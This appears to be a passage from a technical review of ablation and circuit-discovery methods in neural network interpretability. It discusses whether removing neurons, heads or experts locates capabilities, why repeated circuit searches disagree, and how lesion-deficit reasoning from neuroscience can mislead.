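The paper concludes that separable neurons form "where and only where training data was modular at the token level". However, its experiments involved no training and varied only the text used to examine already trained models. The explanation is plausible, because training on Chinese text could repeatedly adjust neurons that English text rarely uses, while training on biology and physics text would adjust mostly the same neurons. Training two models on the same physics text, but using a separate set of tokens for that text in one of them, would test the explanation.

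Han and colleagues' results count against the "only where" part. Their social and physical reasoning tasks are both in ordinary English, yet each set of neurons mattered more within its own domain. Removing neurons for formal reasoning, which includes arithmetic, logic and code, lowered accuracy by 32.0% on other formal tasks and by 3.0% on tasks outside that domain. Grouping the 46 tasks only by the neurons they shared nearly reproduced the four domains. Models without their language neurons made grammatical mistakes but still mostly reasoned soundly. Removing the physical reasoning neurons led models to wrong conclusions, though their sentences were well formed.

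The difference may come from how the two studies choose neurons. Han and colleagues look for neurons that affect the answer when a detail of the problem changes, whereas the other study uses shares, which measure only activity. A neuron that is equally active on every subject could still matter for just one kind of reasoning. Han and colleagues also use much larger models. School subjects may also be the wrong way to divide up what a model does in English.

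*Decodable But Not Detachable* gives some support to a different division. In all three models, removing the code neurons lowered accuracy on 150 school mathematics problems by 16–24 percentage points more than removing random neurons did, so these neurons serve mathematics as well as code. Removing the Chinese neurons also lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy by ten points. The paper attributes this to Chinese mathematics in Llama's training data but gives no figures on that data, and Qwen2.5 1.5B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, lost only 1.3 points.

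### Parts for mathematics

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, looked for weights specific to mathematics. They scored each weight by its absolute value times the size of its input, summed over a set of texts. They took the weights with the highest scores on mathematics problems and discarded any that also scored among the highest on reading comprehension or general knowledge.

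Zeroing the weights left after the subtraction made five models, each with 1 to 8 billion weights, unable to solve school mathematics problems. Their scores for reading and general knowledge fell about as much as they did after random pruning. Without the subtraction, pruning also destroyed reading and general knowledge. LAPE gave inconsistent results on mathematics. The chosen weights were spread roughly evenly across the layers, with no distinct mathematics region.

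A model that could no longer write a long, coherent answer would show the same pattern, because the mathematics problems require a written solution with several steps, while the comparison tasks only require choosing an option. Multiplying the chosen weights by 1.01 or 1.1 raised mathematics scores by 4–17% without noticeable harm elsewhere, which is some evidence against this explanation, although scaling random weights sometimes helped too.

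Simple sums avoid the problem because their answers are short. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. With every other feed-forward neuron in that layer set to zero, the model got 86% of additions right, compared with 95% when intact. All but one of the neurons it uses for cyclic quantities such as hours were among the same 28, so these neurons seem to belong to an operation that several tasks share. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which removing arithmetic neurons left many other abilities comparatively unaffected.

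### Five attention heads

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads instead. Choosing five heads greedily from the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B takes 5,120 evaluations of the model, and their method needs only 100 or 200. In each evaluation, they zero a random 1–5% of the heads and record the score. They model the score in evaluation i as

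y_i = β₀ + Σ Φ_ij x_j + noise,

where β₀ is the baseline score, Φ_ij is 1 if head j was off and 0 otherwise, and x_j is the effect of switching it off. There are more unknown effects than measurements, so many solutions fit equally well. The researchers minimize the squared error plus a penalty on Σ |x_j|, which sets most effects to exactly zero. The heads with the most negative effects are the candidates. This kind of recovery, called compressed sensing, works if few heads matter and their effects roughly add up.

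Heads that can compensate for each other's removal violate the second assumption. If each evaluation removes 2% of the heads, both heads in a given pair are removed in only about 0.04% of evaluations, so a set of 100 evaluations will almost certainly not include one that removes both.

The table gives scores before and after removing the five heads found for each capability. The swearing score is the number of swear words relative to the intact model.

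| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9 → 10.1 | 32.2 → 25.3 | 100 → 27.0 | 41.6 → 8.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7 → 24.8 | 46.2 → 35.8 | 100 → 64.0 | 67.3 → 47.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5 → 37.8 | 58.4 → 46.7 | 100 → 20.0 | 65.5 → 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.5 → 31.9 | 53.6 → 4.6 | 100 → 78.2 | 29.2 → 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.6 → 22.1 | 37.6 → 2.7 | 100 → 38.8 | 38.9 → 11.2 |
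| Qwen2.5 14B | 45.8 → 22.5 | 36.0 → 0.0 | 100 → 67.4 | 56.6 → 26.5 |

Average accuracy on four general multiple-choice tests fell by at most 3.7 points. Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its mathematics score by only 6 points. Mean ablation did nearly as much damage as zeroing.

In that model, two heads account for most of the loss in mathematics. Earlier researchers had found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Disabling the heads chosen on word problems lowered accuracy on plain arithmetic by 60 points, more than on the word problems themselves. The model may therefore be losing access to the numbers rather than the ability to reason about them.

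Bair and colleagues set aside what they call universal heads before measuring specificity. Removing just one of these from Llama 3.1 8B lowered scores by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in programming and 38 on the general tests. Mathematics therefore depends on these heads as well as on the ones specific to it. The specific heads are also far from sufficient, since the model performed poorly when the researchers kept them and removed most of the others.

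Their results give little support to their conclusion that larger models localize capabilities more strongly. With five heads removed, the smallest Llama model lost 69% of its mathematics score and the largest lost 52%, although five heads are a larger share of the heads in a small model. Among the Qwen models, the mid-sized one lost the most.

Hazardous knowledge did not localize in the same way. On a multiple-choice test with parts on dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, removing the five heads found for each part lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by only 0.5–3.2 points. In the two smaller Llama models, removing a single head lowered scores on all three parts, and on a broad test of general knowledge, to about chance. Most other scores barely changed. Bair and colleagues infer that the head helps with the format of these questions, not with the hazardous knowledge.

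### Reasoning about other minds

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people. Pragmatic reasoning is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as in irony. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models use the same units for both.

They compared stories that require thinking about mental states with matched stories that do not. For example, in one story a man doesn't know that someone has moved his keys, and in another a printed bus schedule is out of date. In each of 20 models, they selected up to 1% of the units in the layer outputs, choosing those whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story, and set them to zero. As a control, they zeroed the same number of units whose activity differed least.

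Removing the chosen units lowered accuracy on both theory of mind and pragmatics, which fits the idea that the two abilities share units, but removing the control units caused most of the same drop. In a regression on accuracy, the effect of removing the chosen units was 0.25 for theory of mind and 0.30 for pragmatics, only 0.06 and 0.07 more than the effect of removing the control units. If these figures are on the usual log-odds scale, a model with 60% accuracy on theory of mind would fall to about 54% without the chosen units and 55% without the control units.

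The evidence that the units are specific to social reasoning is even weaker. Tsvilodub and colleagues could not establish that removing them harmed pragmatics more than general language tests. Removing them also harmed the ability to track objects through a text about as much as it harmed the social tasks. Working out where someone will look for his keys requires keeping track of the keys, so the contrast may have selected units that track objects. Only three of the eight selection methods clearly did more harm than their controls, and the method based on communication was not one of them.

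### Experts and single facts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the natural unit is an expert, one of the sub-networks the gating network chooses among. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, studied two models with 128 experts per layer that use eight for each token. They asked obscure factual questions in up to 42 languages, then looked for experts that each model used more heavily in the languages where it answered correctly. They excluded experts that were highly active on many questions.

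Blocking the roughly 20 experts found for a question, out of about 6,000, made 48.0% of correct answers wrong in GLM-4.5-Air and 35.5% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Blocking the experts found for a different question did so in about 7% of cases, and blocking random experts did so in 4–5%.

Differences in how often the experts are active could explain part of this gap. Each token uses only one expert in 16, so most random experts would have been idle anyway, whereas the selected experts tended to be active during correct answers. A stricter control would block experts that are equally active on the same question whether or not the answer is right. The test also reuses the answers from which the researchers selected the experts, so holding out some languages would make it more convincing.

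Facts that a model knew in more than 80% of languages were harder to remove. Blocking experts also corrected 3–4% of wrong answers, which Bandarkar and colleagues take as a sign that models can retrieve the same fact in other ways.

### Comparing the evidence for specificity

| Removed parts | Comparison tasks | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Culture neurons | Text from other cultures | Language or style |
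| Language and code neurons | Text in the other domains | Little for languages; code neurons also serve mathematics |
| Neurons for kinds of reasoning | 45 other tasks | Similar wording, in part |
| Mathematics weights | Reading, general knowledge | Trouble writing long answers |
| Mathematics heads | Four general tests | Loss of access to the numbers |
| Theory of mind units | Language tests, object tracking | Tracking objects |
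| Experts for a fact | Other facts | Higher activity on the question |

Selectivity tends to look greatest when the comparison tasks are least like the target. Mathematics seems separate from reading comprehension but not from code, and theory of mind looks less distinct when compared with object tracking than it would if compared with grammar. Han and colleagues' study is the most informative about skills because it includes many similar tasks and tests removals in both directions. Its weakest results are for social reasoning, where Tsvilodub and colleagues' evidence is also weak.

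Bair and colleagues found heads for both mathematics and programming, but their detailed results do not show how removing one set affects the other task. They could similarly extend their test to measure this. Mathematics depended heavily on the code neurons in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, so this would be a harder test of specificity than the general tests they used.

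## Different masks that explain the same behaviour

Searching twice for the parts of a network behind one behaviour often gives two different masks. Bayazit and colleagues' weight masks for the same facts shared only 3–4% of their weights, and Bhaskar and colleagues' circuits for the same task only partly overlapped. If both masks pass the test, we can't use the test to tell which one is the mechanism.

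A network with three paths illustrates the problem. Each path has value 1 when on and 0 when ablated, and the network outputs

ReLU(a + b + c − 1) − ReLU(a + b + c − 2),

which is 1 if at least two paths are on and 0 otherwise.

| Paths kept | Output | Output of the complement |
|---|---|---|
| a only | 0 | 1 |
| a and b | 1 | 0 |
| a and c | 1 | 0 |
| b and c | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 0 |

Every pair is sufficient, and no smaller set works. A sparsity penalty doesn't distinguish between the pairs because they are the same size. A researcher who finds a and b and takes them for the whole mechanism will wrongly predict that removing a breaks the network. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would reveal the mistake, but a large network has too many subsets to test them all.

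Repeating the search helps in this case. If each pair of paths is equally likely to turn up, each path appears in two-thirds of the masks, so keeping the paths found in most masks recovers all three.

### Counting every circuit in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to check every subnetwork. In one network that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found 85 subnetworks that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. They could interpret the neurons of each subnetwork as logic gates in an average of 536 ways, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

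The count of 85 overstates the disagreement. It includes the complete network, and it can include the same working circuit more than once, with harmless connections added. Counted this way, the three-path network has four circuits, of which only three are minimal. XOR of two inputs is also an easy test to pass, since a randomly chosen function would get all four possible inputs right one time in 16. Still, Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments.

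The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because this left less spare capacity. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Each also works when combined with all the earlier layers, so the full network has at least that many.

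Whether it matters that different masks can explain the same behaviour depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

### Why repeated searches disagree

No one can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search and compare the results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran attribution methods on GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three standard tasks. They made 100 new datasets by sampling the original examples with replacement, and the resulting circuits had an average intersection over union of 0.56.

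Masks for the same behaviour can differ partly because a connection's importance depends on the prompt. In GPT-2, even directly measured effects often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half their average. With the attribution method EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. A connection near the cut-off can therefore enter or leave the circuit when a few examples change.

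The search settings also mattered. On the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, six of seven combinations of settings gave circuits that disagreed with the model on 19–20% of prompts. Two of those circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared only three. On the task of naming the recipient, the circuits had 3–12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. None of these recipient circuits explains the behaviour, so the differences between them are not evidence of rival explanations.

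Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from a true lack of uniqueness. More data or better estimates can reduce instability, but they would make no difference in the three-path network, because all three pairs pass perfectly.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found evidence that some of the variation is noise. EAP with integrated gradients multiplies the average slope by the total change in a connection's value. The paper instead weighted each step's slope by the change during that step. With this method, circuits found from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as before, and often more.

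A second source of variation is the wording of the prompt. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in a verb agreement task, and GPT-2's circuits fell into two groups according to sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because a task can be phrased in endless ways. But they measured overlap by counting shared connections, and circuits with few in common might still do the same thing.

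### Many circuits for copying a word

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested that possibility with a copying task. Each prompt contains six words, then ten others, then the first five again, and the model has to supply the sixth. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture. For each of these five conditions, the researchers ran the greedy method ACDC on three datasets in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, which gave 75 circuits.

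In the largest model, circuits from the same word-frequency band had an average intersection over union of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The gap was at most 0.032 in any model. Repeating the search therefore caused much more of the disagreement than changing the frequency of the words.

The researchers then took the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the added connections served only their own band, they should help little elsewhere. The measure was

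transfer efficiency = average gain in the other conditions / gain in the condition's own.

If the gain were 40 points in the original condition and 36 in the others, the others would retain 90% of the original gain. The actual averages ranged from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1–3%. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

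A control experiment makes it less likely that the method misses differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and give a memorized answer after another. In six models that used different components for the two rules, the method detected differences in both structure and function.

This is good evidence that the different connections are not separate mechanisms for rare and common words. The claim in the paper's title, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, is harder to establish. If a network had two complete copying routes, each would work on every frequency band and pass the transfer test. Removing any of the 75 circuits left accuracy at no more than one in 225, so no complete route remained outside it. But the same would happen if two routes shared a few essential connections. The researchers also swapped internal representations between bands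 and report that they were interchangeable, which is more direct evidence of a common computation.

In the largest model, circuits transferred better from rarer words to more common ones than in the other direction. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands scored 71.7% on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rare words being larger. Under zero ablation, circuits in the larger models fell to near chance, so they also depend on values from the rest of the model.

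### When the score prefers the worse circuit

In *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders warned that faithfulness scores, which researchers would normally use to choose between candidate circuits, are sensitive to how the rest of the model is ablated. Bayat Makou and colleagues later found that keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

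Miller and colleagues also noted that a circuit can be faithful on average while its score varies greatly between prompts. Wu and colleagues consider most of this variation harmless, because faithfulness divides the circuit's effect by the full model's, which exaggerates small differences when the full model's effect is close to zero. For example, if the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, faithfulness is 21 instead of 1, although the outputs differ by only 0.2.

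Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness can identify the better of two circuits of the same size. They used four tasks with published circuits in pretrained models and ten small models built to contain a known mechanism. In a controlled experiment, they replaced parts of each known circuit with other parts, from a single part up to 75% of the circuit, using 30 random seeds for each amount. They used no search method, so any error had to come from the evaluation.

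One ranking ordered the circuits by KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts. A second ordered them by performance on 100 other prompts, with values from unrelated prompts in place of the removed parts. Performance usually meant giving the same answer as the full model, but on the later-year task it meant giving a valid year. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with the lower KL divergence performs worse on the second set.

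When both tests used resample ablation, faithfulness scores ranked 4.4–7.8% of pairs of altered circuits in the wrong order on the four pretrained tasks. On the later-year task, the rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4% when the faithfulness test used zero ablation instead.

Geng and colleagues then ran four search methods with 30 seeds per task. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs on the pretrained tasks, and its last column gives the average performance lost in misranked pairs under resample ablation, in percentage points. Edge-SP learns a mask over connections.

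| Method | Resample | Mean | Zero | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 | 1.82 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 1.10 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 | 0.87 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 | 1.96 |

Many of the misranked pairs under resample ablation are near-ties. The study tested each prompt with three sets of replacement values, so on a task with one answer per prompt, each answer counts for a third of a point. In the controlled experiment, the median loss on the pretrained tasks was one point, and only 333 of 2,879 misranked pairs lost five points or more. With zeros, 10,607 of 16,234 did, so those errors were usually much larger.

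Some misrankings may not be errors. Suppose the full model gives two names probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 ranks the other name first, but its KL divergence from the full model is only 0.007. A circuit that gives them 0.95 and 0.05 ranks the same name first as the model, with a divergence of 0.69. The first circuit scores better on faithfulness and worse on answer agreement, but it reproduces the model's uncertainty far better.

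The results for mean and zero ablation also depend on accepting resample ablation as the standard. A researcher who prefers zero ablation could use the same disagreement to argue that resampling ranks the circuits wrongly. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their standard measures behaviour, and that a circuit can reproduce the model's answers without being its mechanism.

They attribute the errors to the unusual inputs that the remaining parts receive after ablation. To test this, they took 100 pairs that stayed misranked on new prompts and restored the normal values of some removed connections. In 96 pairs, at least one choice of connections corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. However, the search could try up to 50 choices per pair, and close rankings may be easy to reverse. Applying the same search to correctly ranked pairs would show how often it reverses correct rankings.

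### What a proof adds

All of these tests use a finite sample of prompts, so a circuit may pass by luck. Hadad and colleagues instead use software that can prove statements about a network over a continuous range of inputs. If f_G(z) is the network's output on input z and f_C(z) the circuit's, they require

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every z within a set distance of the chosen examples, where δ is the allowed error. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network, and the software tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ. In their experiments on image models, tiny changes to the input could break the faithfulness of circuits found by ordinary sampling.

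A second guarantee is that the circuit stays close to the network when the removed parts are set to any combination of values they can take on inputs in a given range. This makes the result less dependent on one choice of replacement, but it does not cover values that the removed parts never take on those inputs, which may include zero.

Neither guarantee makes the circuit unique. A locally minimal circuit may not be the smallest. The six-unit XOR network has five sufficient sets from which no group of units can be removed: unit 1 alone, and each of units 2 and 3 paired with either unit 4 or unit 5. Requiring the smallest possible set would leave only unit 1. In the three-path network, all three pairs would still meet this requirement.

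### Checks for a single mask

Before reporting a single mask, a researcher should repeat the search with different seeds and resampled data. In their study of variance, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average intersection over union is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. The circuits for copying words would fall below this threshold in all five models, although the repeated runs for those circuits used new data and numbered only three per condition. The threshold should also be compared with the overlap expected by chance, which is about 0.82 for random masks that each keep 90% of the units. If the masks differ, running each on the others' inputs can show whether the differences affect behaviour. A practical way to combine the masks is to keep the connections selected in most runs, which raised accuracy by about five points in Bayat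 Makou and colleagues' experiments.

The mask should also work on held-out inputs, including prompts worded differently. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that new examples of the same template are too easy a test for a claim about a whole task. At least two kinds of ablation are also needed to show how far the circuit depends on values from the rest of the model.

The search method should recover a known mechanism where one exists, and a high score does not establish that it has. In nine of the ten models with known mechanisms, EAP with integrated gradients found circuits that agreed with the model slightly more often, on average, than the true mechanism did. In one of them, 30 different masks with 111 connections each averaged 100% agreement, compared with 99.89% for the true mechanism. The benchmark lists only 13 connections for that mechanism, but Geng and colleagues had to include every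 outgoing connection of its components to reproduce its output, which raised the total to 111. The 30 masks may therefore share the same essential connections and differ only in ones that hardly matter. Checking which of the 13 listed connections each mask keeps would settle this.

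## The argument from breakdown to location

A mask can be stable across searches, work on held-out prompts and do far more damage than random masks, and still leave open where in the network the capability is. Researchers who remove a set of units S and see a capability C fail often conclude that C is located in S. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Removing S destroys C.
2. The loss does not come from general damage to the network.
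3. Other capabilities survive the removal.
4. S does not merely supply something that C needs.
5. Therefore, S is where the network carries out C.

Ablation experiments can test the first three statements. The fourth often goes untested, and the conclusion does not follow without it.

Neurologists have long argued this way. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* calls it the lesion-deficit approach and traces it to Broca and Wernicke in the 19th century. Brenda Milner and colleagues studied a famous later patient, H.M., after surgeons had removed parts of his temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus. He had severe difficulty forming new memories, so researchers inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for forming them. Such evidence is valuable because it concerns causes and not just correlations, but the patient's brain may have been abnormal before the damage. Network researchers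 avoid this problem because they can run the same network with and without S.

### Losing a capability

A test score can collapse even though the network still has the capability. The replacement values may have put the network in an abnormal state, or the capability may survive in a form that the test does not detect. Jain and colleagues' fine-tuned models did badly at counting one letter, but did it well again once the researchers removed a few neurons. One reply is that these experiments define a capability as success on a test, so failing the test means losing the capability. That definition makes the premise true, but the argument then locates only the ability to pass that test.

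Removing S might also have impaired the capability by damaging the network in general. Comparing S with matched random sets answers much of this objection. But removing a bottleneck that every task depends on would also do far more damage than removing a random set, so researchers have to test other capabilities too.

Other capabilities may survive the damage only because they are easier. Suppose tasks A and B draw on one shared resource, and A needs 80% of it while B needs 40%. Damage that leaves 60% of the resource intact will make the network fail at A but not B, even though neither task has parts of its own.

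### Double dissociation

If a lesion impairs task A but not task B, A may just need more of a resource that both tasks share. Damage to that resource could not destroy B and spare A, so neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, in which a second lesion impairs B but not A. The patient H.M. could not form lasting memories of new events, but he could still repeat a short list of digits right after hearing it. Other patients can hold hardly any digits in mind but still form lasting memories. Together, these cases rule out the explanation that lasting memories are just harder to form than brief ones.

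A double dissociation is good evidence that two tasks do not depend on the same parts to the same degree, but it does not show that each task has its own module. In 1995, the psychologist David Plaut showed this with a network that pronounced written words through their meanings. Some damage impaired its reading of concrete words more than abstract ones, and other damage did the reverse, although the network had no separate components for the two kinds of word.

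A network with two units shows how this can happen. Suppose unit 1 contributes 2 points to task A and 1 to task B, while unit 2 contributes 1 to A and 2 to B. The network succeeds at a task if the two contributions to that task add up to at least 2 points.

| Units kept | Points for A | Points for B | Tasks the network can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 3 | A and B |
| Unit 1 only | 2 | 1 | A |
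| Unit 2 only | 1 | 2 | B |

Each removal destroys one task and spares the other, even though both units contribute to both tasks. The split also depends on the score required for success. If the threshold were 3 points, either removal would destroy both tasks, and at 1 point, neither removal would destroy any task. Reporting the size of each drop in performance, as Han and colleagues did, makes it easier to see how far a separation is a matter of degree.

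### A radio and a microprocessor

Even if the loss is real and selective, S might only supply something to the parts that perform the task. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, a 2006 interview, the psychologist Richard Gregory uses a radio to explain the difficulty. Taking out a part may make the radio howl, but that does not mean the part was a howl suppressor. Removing it leaves a different system, in which every other part works under changed conditions. Gregory accepts that functions such as vision have rough locations in the brain, but he objects to working out what each piece does by removing it.

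*Modeling and Theories of Pathophysiology and Physiology of the Basal Ganglia–Thalamic–Cortical System* attributes a similar comparison, from the early 1900s, to the neurologist Francis Walshe. Broken teeth in a car's differential gear cause a clunking sound, but the gear's purpose is not to prevent clunking. Likewise, a stroke in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, can cause involuntary movements, but it doesn't follow that the structure's function is to prevent them.

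The same mistake is possible with language models. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, removing certain attention heads improved arithmetic, but those heads do not necessarily suppress arithmetic. They may carry an input that another task needs.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested lesion experiments on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor family in the Apple I and an early Atari games console, and ran three games on the simulation: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They damaged one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on. They counted a game as lost if the system never drew its first frame.

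| Games lost | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 | 44.4% |
| Two | 200 | 5.7% |
| One | 186 | 5.3% |
| None | 1,565 | 44.6% |

The 186 transistors in the third row meet the first three conditions of the argument. Damaging any one of them stops one game, but the processor still works and the other two games still start. Two of these transistors form a double dissociation if damaging them stops different games. But no transistor is specific to *Donkey Kong* or any other game, because the transistors implement simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use. If only one game needs a certain operation before its first frame, a fault in that operation will stop only that game. Jonas and Kording call the apparent specialization grossly misleading and doubt that it would carry over to other games.

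Checking what a part responds to does not solve the problem. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the five examples they present had no direct role in setting that brightness. A unit can therefore be necessary for a task, and active when the task is performed, without being where the task is carried out.

A defender of ablation can reply that games are a poor choice of task because each one combines many operations. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They expect lesions to be more informative if the processor repeats a single mathematical operation, or if the experimenter controls exactly which code is running. Knowing in advance that processors contain adders would also help, because one could then search for them. For language models, this suggests testing abilities that are as close as possible to single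 operations. A word problem, by contrast, requires a model to find the numbers as well as add them.

The analogy is limited because engineers designed the processor, while training shapes a neural network. Jonas and Kording also warn against generalizing from processors to brains. They tested each damaged processor only until the first frame, so some of the 1,565 transistors whose loss seemed harmless may matter later in a game. However, the study provides up to 186 counterexamples, and one clear case is enough to show that a selective breakdown does not guarantee a specialized part.

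A second removal can reveal that the first set of units was not carrying out the task. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* describes paradoxical lesion effects, first observed in cats, in which a second lesion reverses the deficit caused by the first. One theory is that the first lesion frees a competing region from inhibition, and the second damages that region. In the paper's small artificial network, one of the most critical connections is a loop that inhibits a node whose output means "no action". The loop matters because it suppresses that node, not because it works out which action to take.

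In the six-unit XOR network described earlier, removing unit 2 makes the answer wrong, but removing unit 3 as well makes it right again, so unit 2 can't be where the network computes the answer. Failing to find such a second removal would be weaker evidence that a unit does compute the answer, because a large network has an enormous number of possible combinations.

Even units that contribute to a capability may be only one group among many that do. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* argues that when an ability depends on a distributed system, a symptom shows only that some part of the system is damaged. Damage to Broca's area can cause difficulty in producing speech, for example, but the paper objects to some researchers' assumption that anyone with this difficulty has damage there. Masks raise the same problem. Bayazit and colleagues found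 barely overlapping weight masks for the same facts, and inferring a location from each mask would place those facts in several nearly separate locations.

### When removal does no harm

Researchers also reason in the opposite direction, concluding that C is not in S if removing S leaves C intact. This inference fails in the OR network, where either path can do the whole task. It also fails under self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated one within the same forward pass. Unlike recovery after a brain injury, self-repair happens without any change to the network's weights.

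Researchers can measure self-repair by comparing a component's direct contribution to the answer with the effect of removing it. If a head adds 2 to the logit difference but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.5, changes elsewhere in the network have made up the other 1.5. The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 compensate in this way.

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that other layers of a language model can compensate for an ablated attention layer, and named this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda later measured this self-repair after removing single attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of one narrow task. They found that it was widespread but incomplete, and that its strength varied greatly from prompt to prompt.

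A transformer can compensate for a removed head without a dedicated backup, because a normalization step divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the output is produced. Suppose the stream is (6, 8), which has length 10, and the first number supports the right answer. Dividing by the length turns that number into 0.6. If one head contributed (3, 4), removing it leaves (3, 4), which has length 5, and the first number still becomes 3/5 = 0.6. Removing the head doesn't change the final value, even though the head supplied half of the support for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda identified this rescaling as one cause of self-repair.

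Ablation may also do little harm because it leaves the relevant information in place. Researchers often train a linear probe to read a quantity from a layer and then remove the direction that the probe uses. If h is the layer's activation vector and w is the probe's direction, with length 1, the ablated vector is

h′ = h − (h · w)w.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a new probe on h′ to check whether the quantity was gone. The models were small transformers and several kinds of recurrent network, trained to track whether a string had contained an odd or even number of ones, the result of successive reorderings of three items, or the depth of nested brackets. In 58 of 60 models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

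Jiang gives the example of a layer that holds the same value y twice, as (y, y). If a probe reads the first copy, removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy. A model that uses the second copy will perform as before, while a model that uses the first will fail even though y is still available. The size of the drop in performance therefore doesn't show whether the model needs y.

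A stricter test removes one direction after another until no linear probe does better than chance. Jiang stopped after 100 directions in layers with 128 dimensions. The table gives the loss of accuracy on the first two tasks. For sets of directions, this loss is given as a share of the accuracy above chance.

| Removed | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| One probe direction | 0–4.9% |
| All the directions found | 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model type |
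| Random directions, same number | 0–3.9% |

The small losses from single directions were therefore misleading. The exception was Mamba, one of the recurrent models, on the odd-or-even task, where the loss averaged 46% and varied widely. In one Mamba model, no linear probe could recover the answer after 23 removals, yet accuracy did not fall, perhaps because the layer also encoded the answer nonlinearly. Most of the successful removals eliminated more than half of the layer's dimensions, so they are better evidence that the model needs the information than that the information is confined to a small part of the layer.

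### A search for backup circuits

Redundancy is not universal. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) looked explicitly for backups in how GPT-2, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B choose between animate and inanimate nouns. For example, a person is a likely continuation of "The victim was examined by the", while an object or event is more likely after "The victim was blinded by the". The score was the average logit of 400–450 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of inanimate nouns.

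Punzo and colleagues ranked connections by attribution with integrated gradients and took the smallest circuit that was at least 85% faithful. It contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen and 7–13% in the other models. Giving the 20 highest-ranked connections their values from the matched prompt lowered faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06, depending on the model. When they did the same with 109 other sets of 20 from the top 200 in each model, faithfulness never fell below 0.58.

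They then deleted the whole circuit and searched the rest of the model for a replacement. The best replacement had a faithfulness of 0.0004. When they deleted only the top 20 connections, the best replacement reached 0.06. They conclude that there is no strong, compact backup. But they acknowledge that a different objective might reveal one, or that the redundancy might be spread over a very large set of connections.

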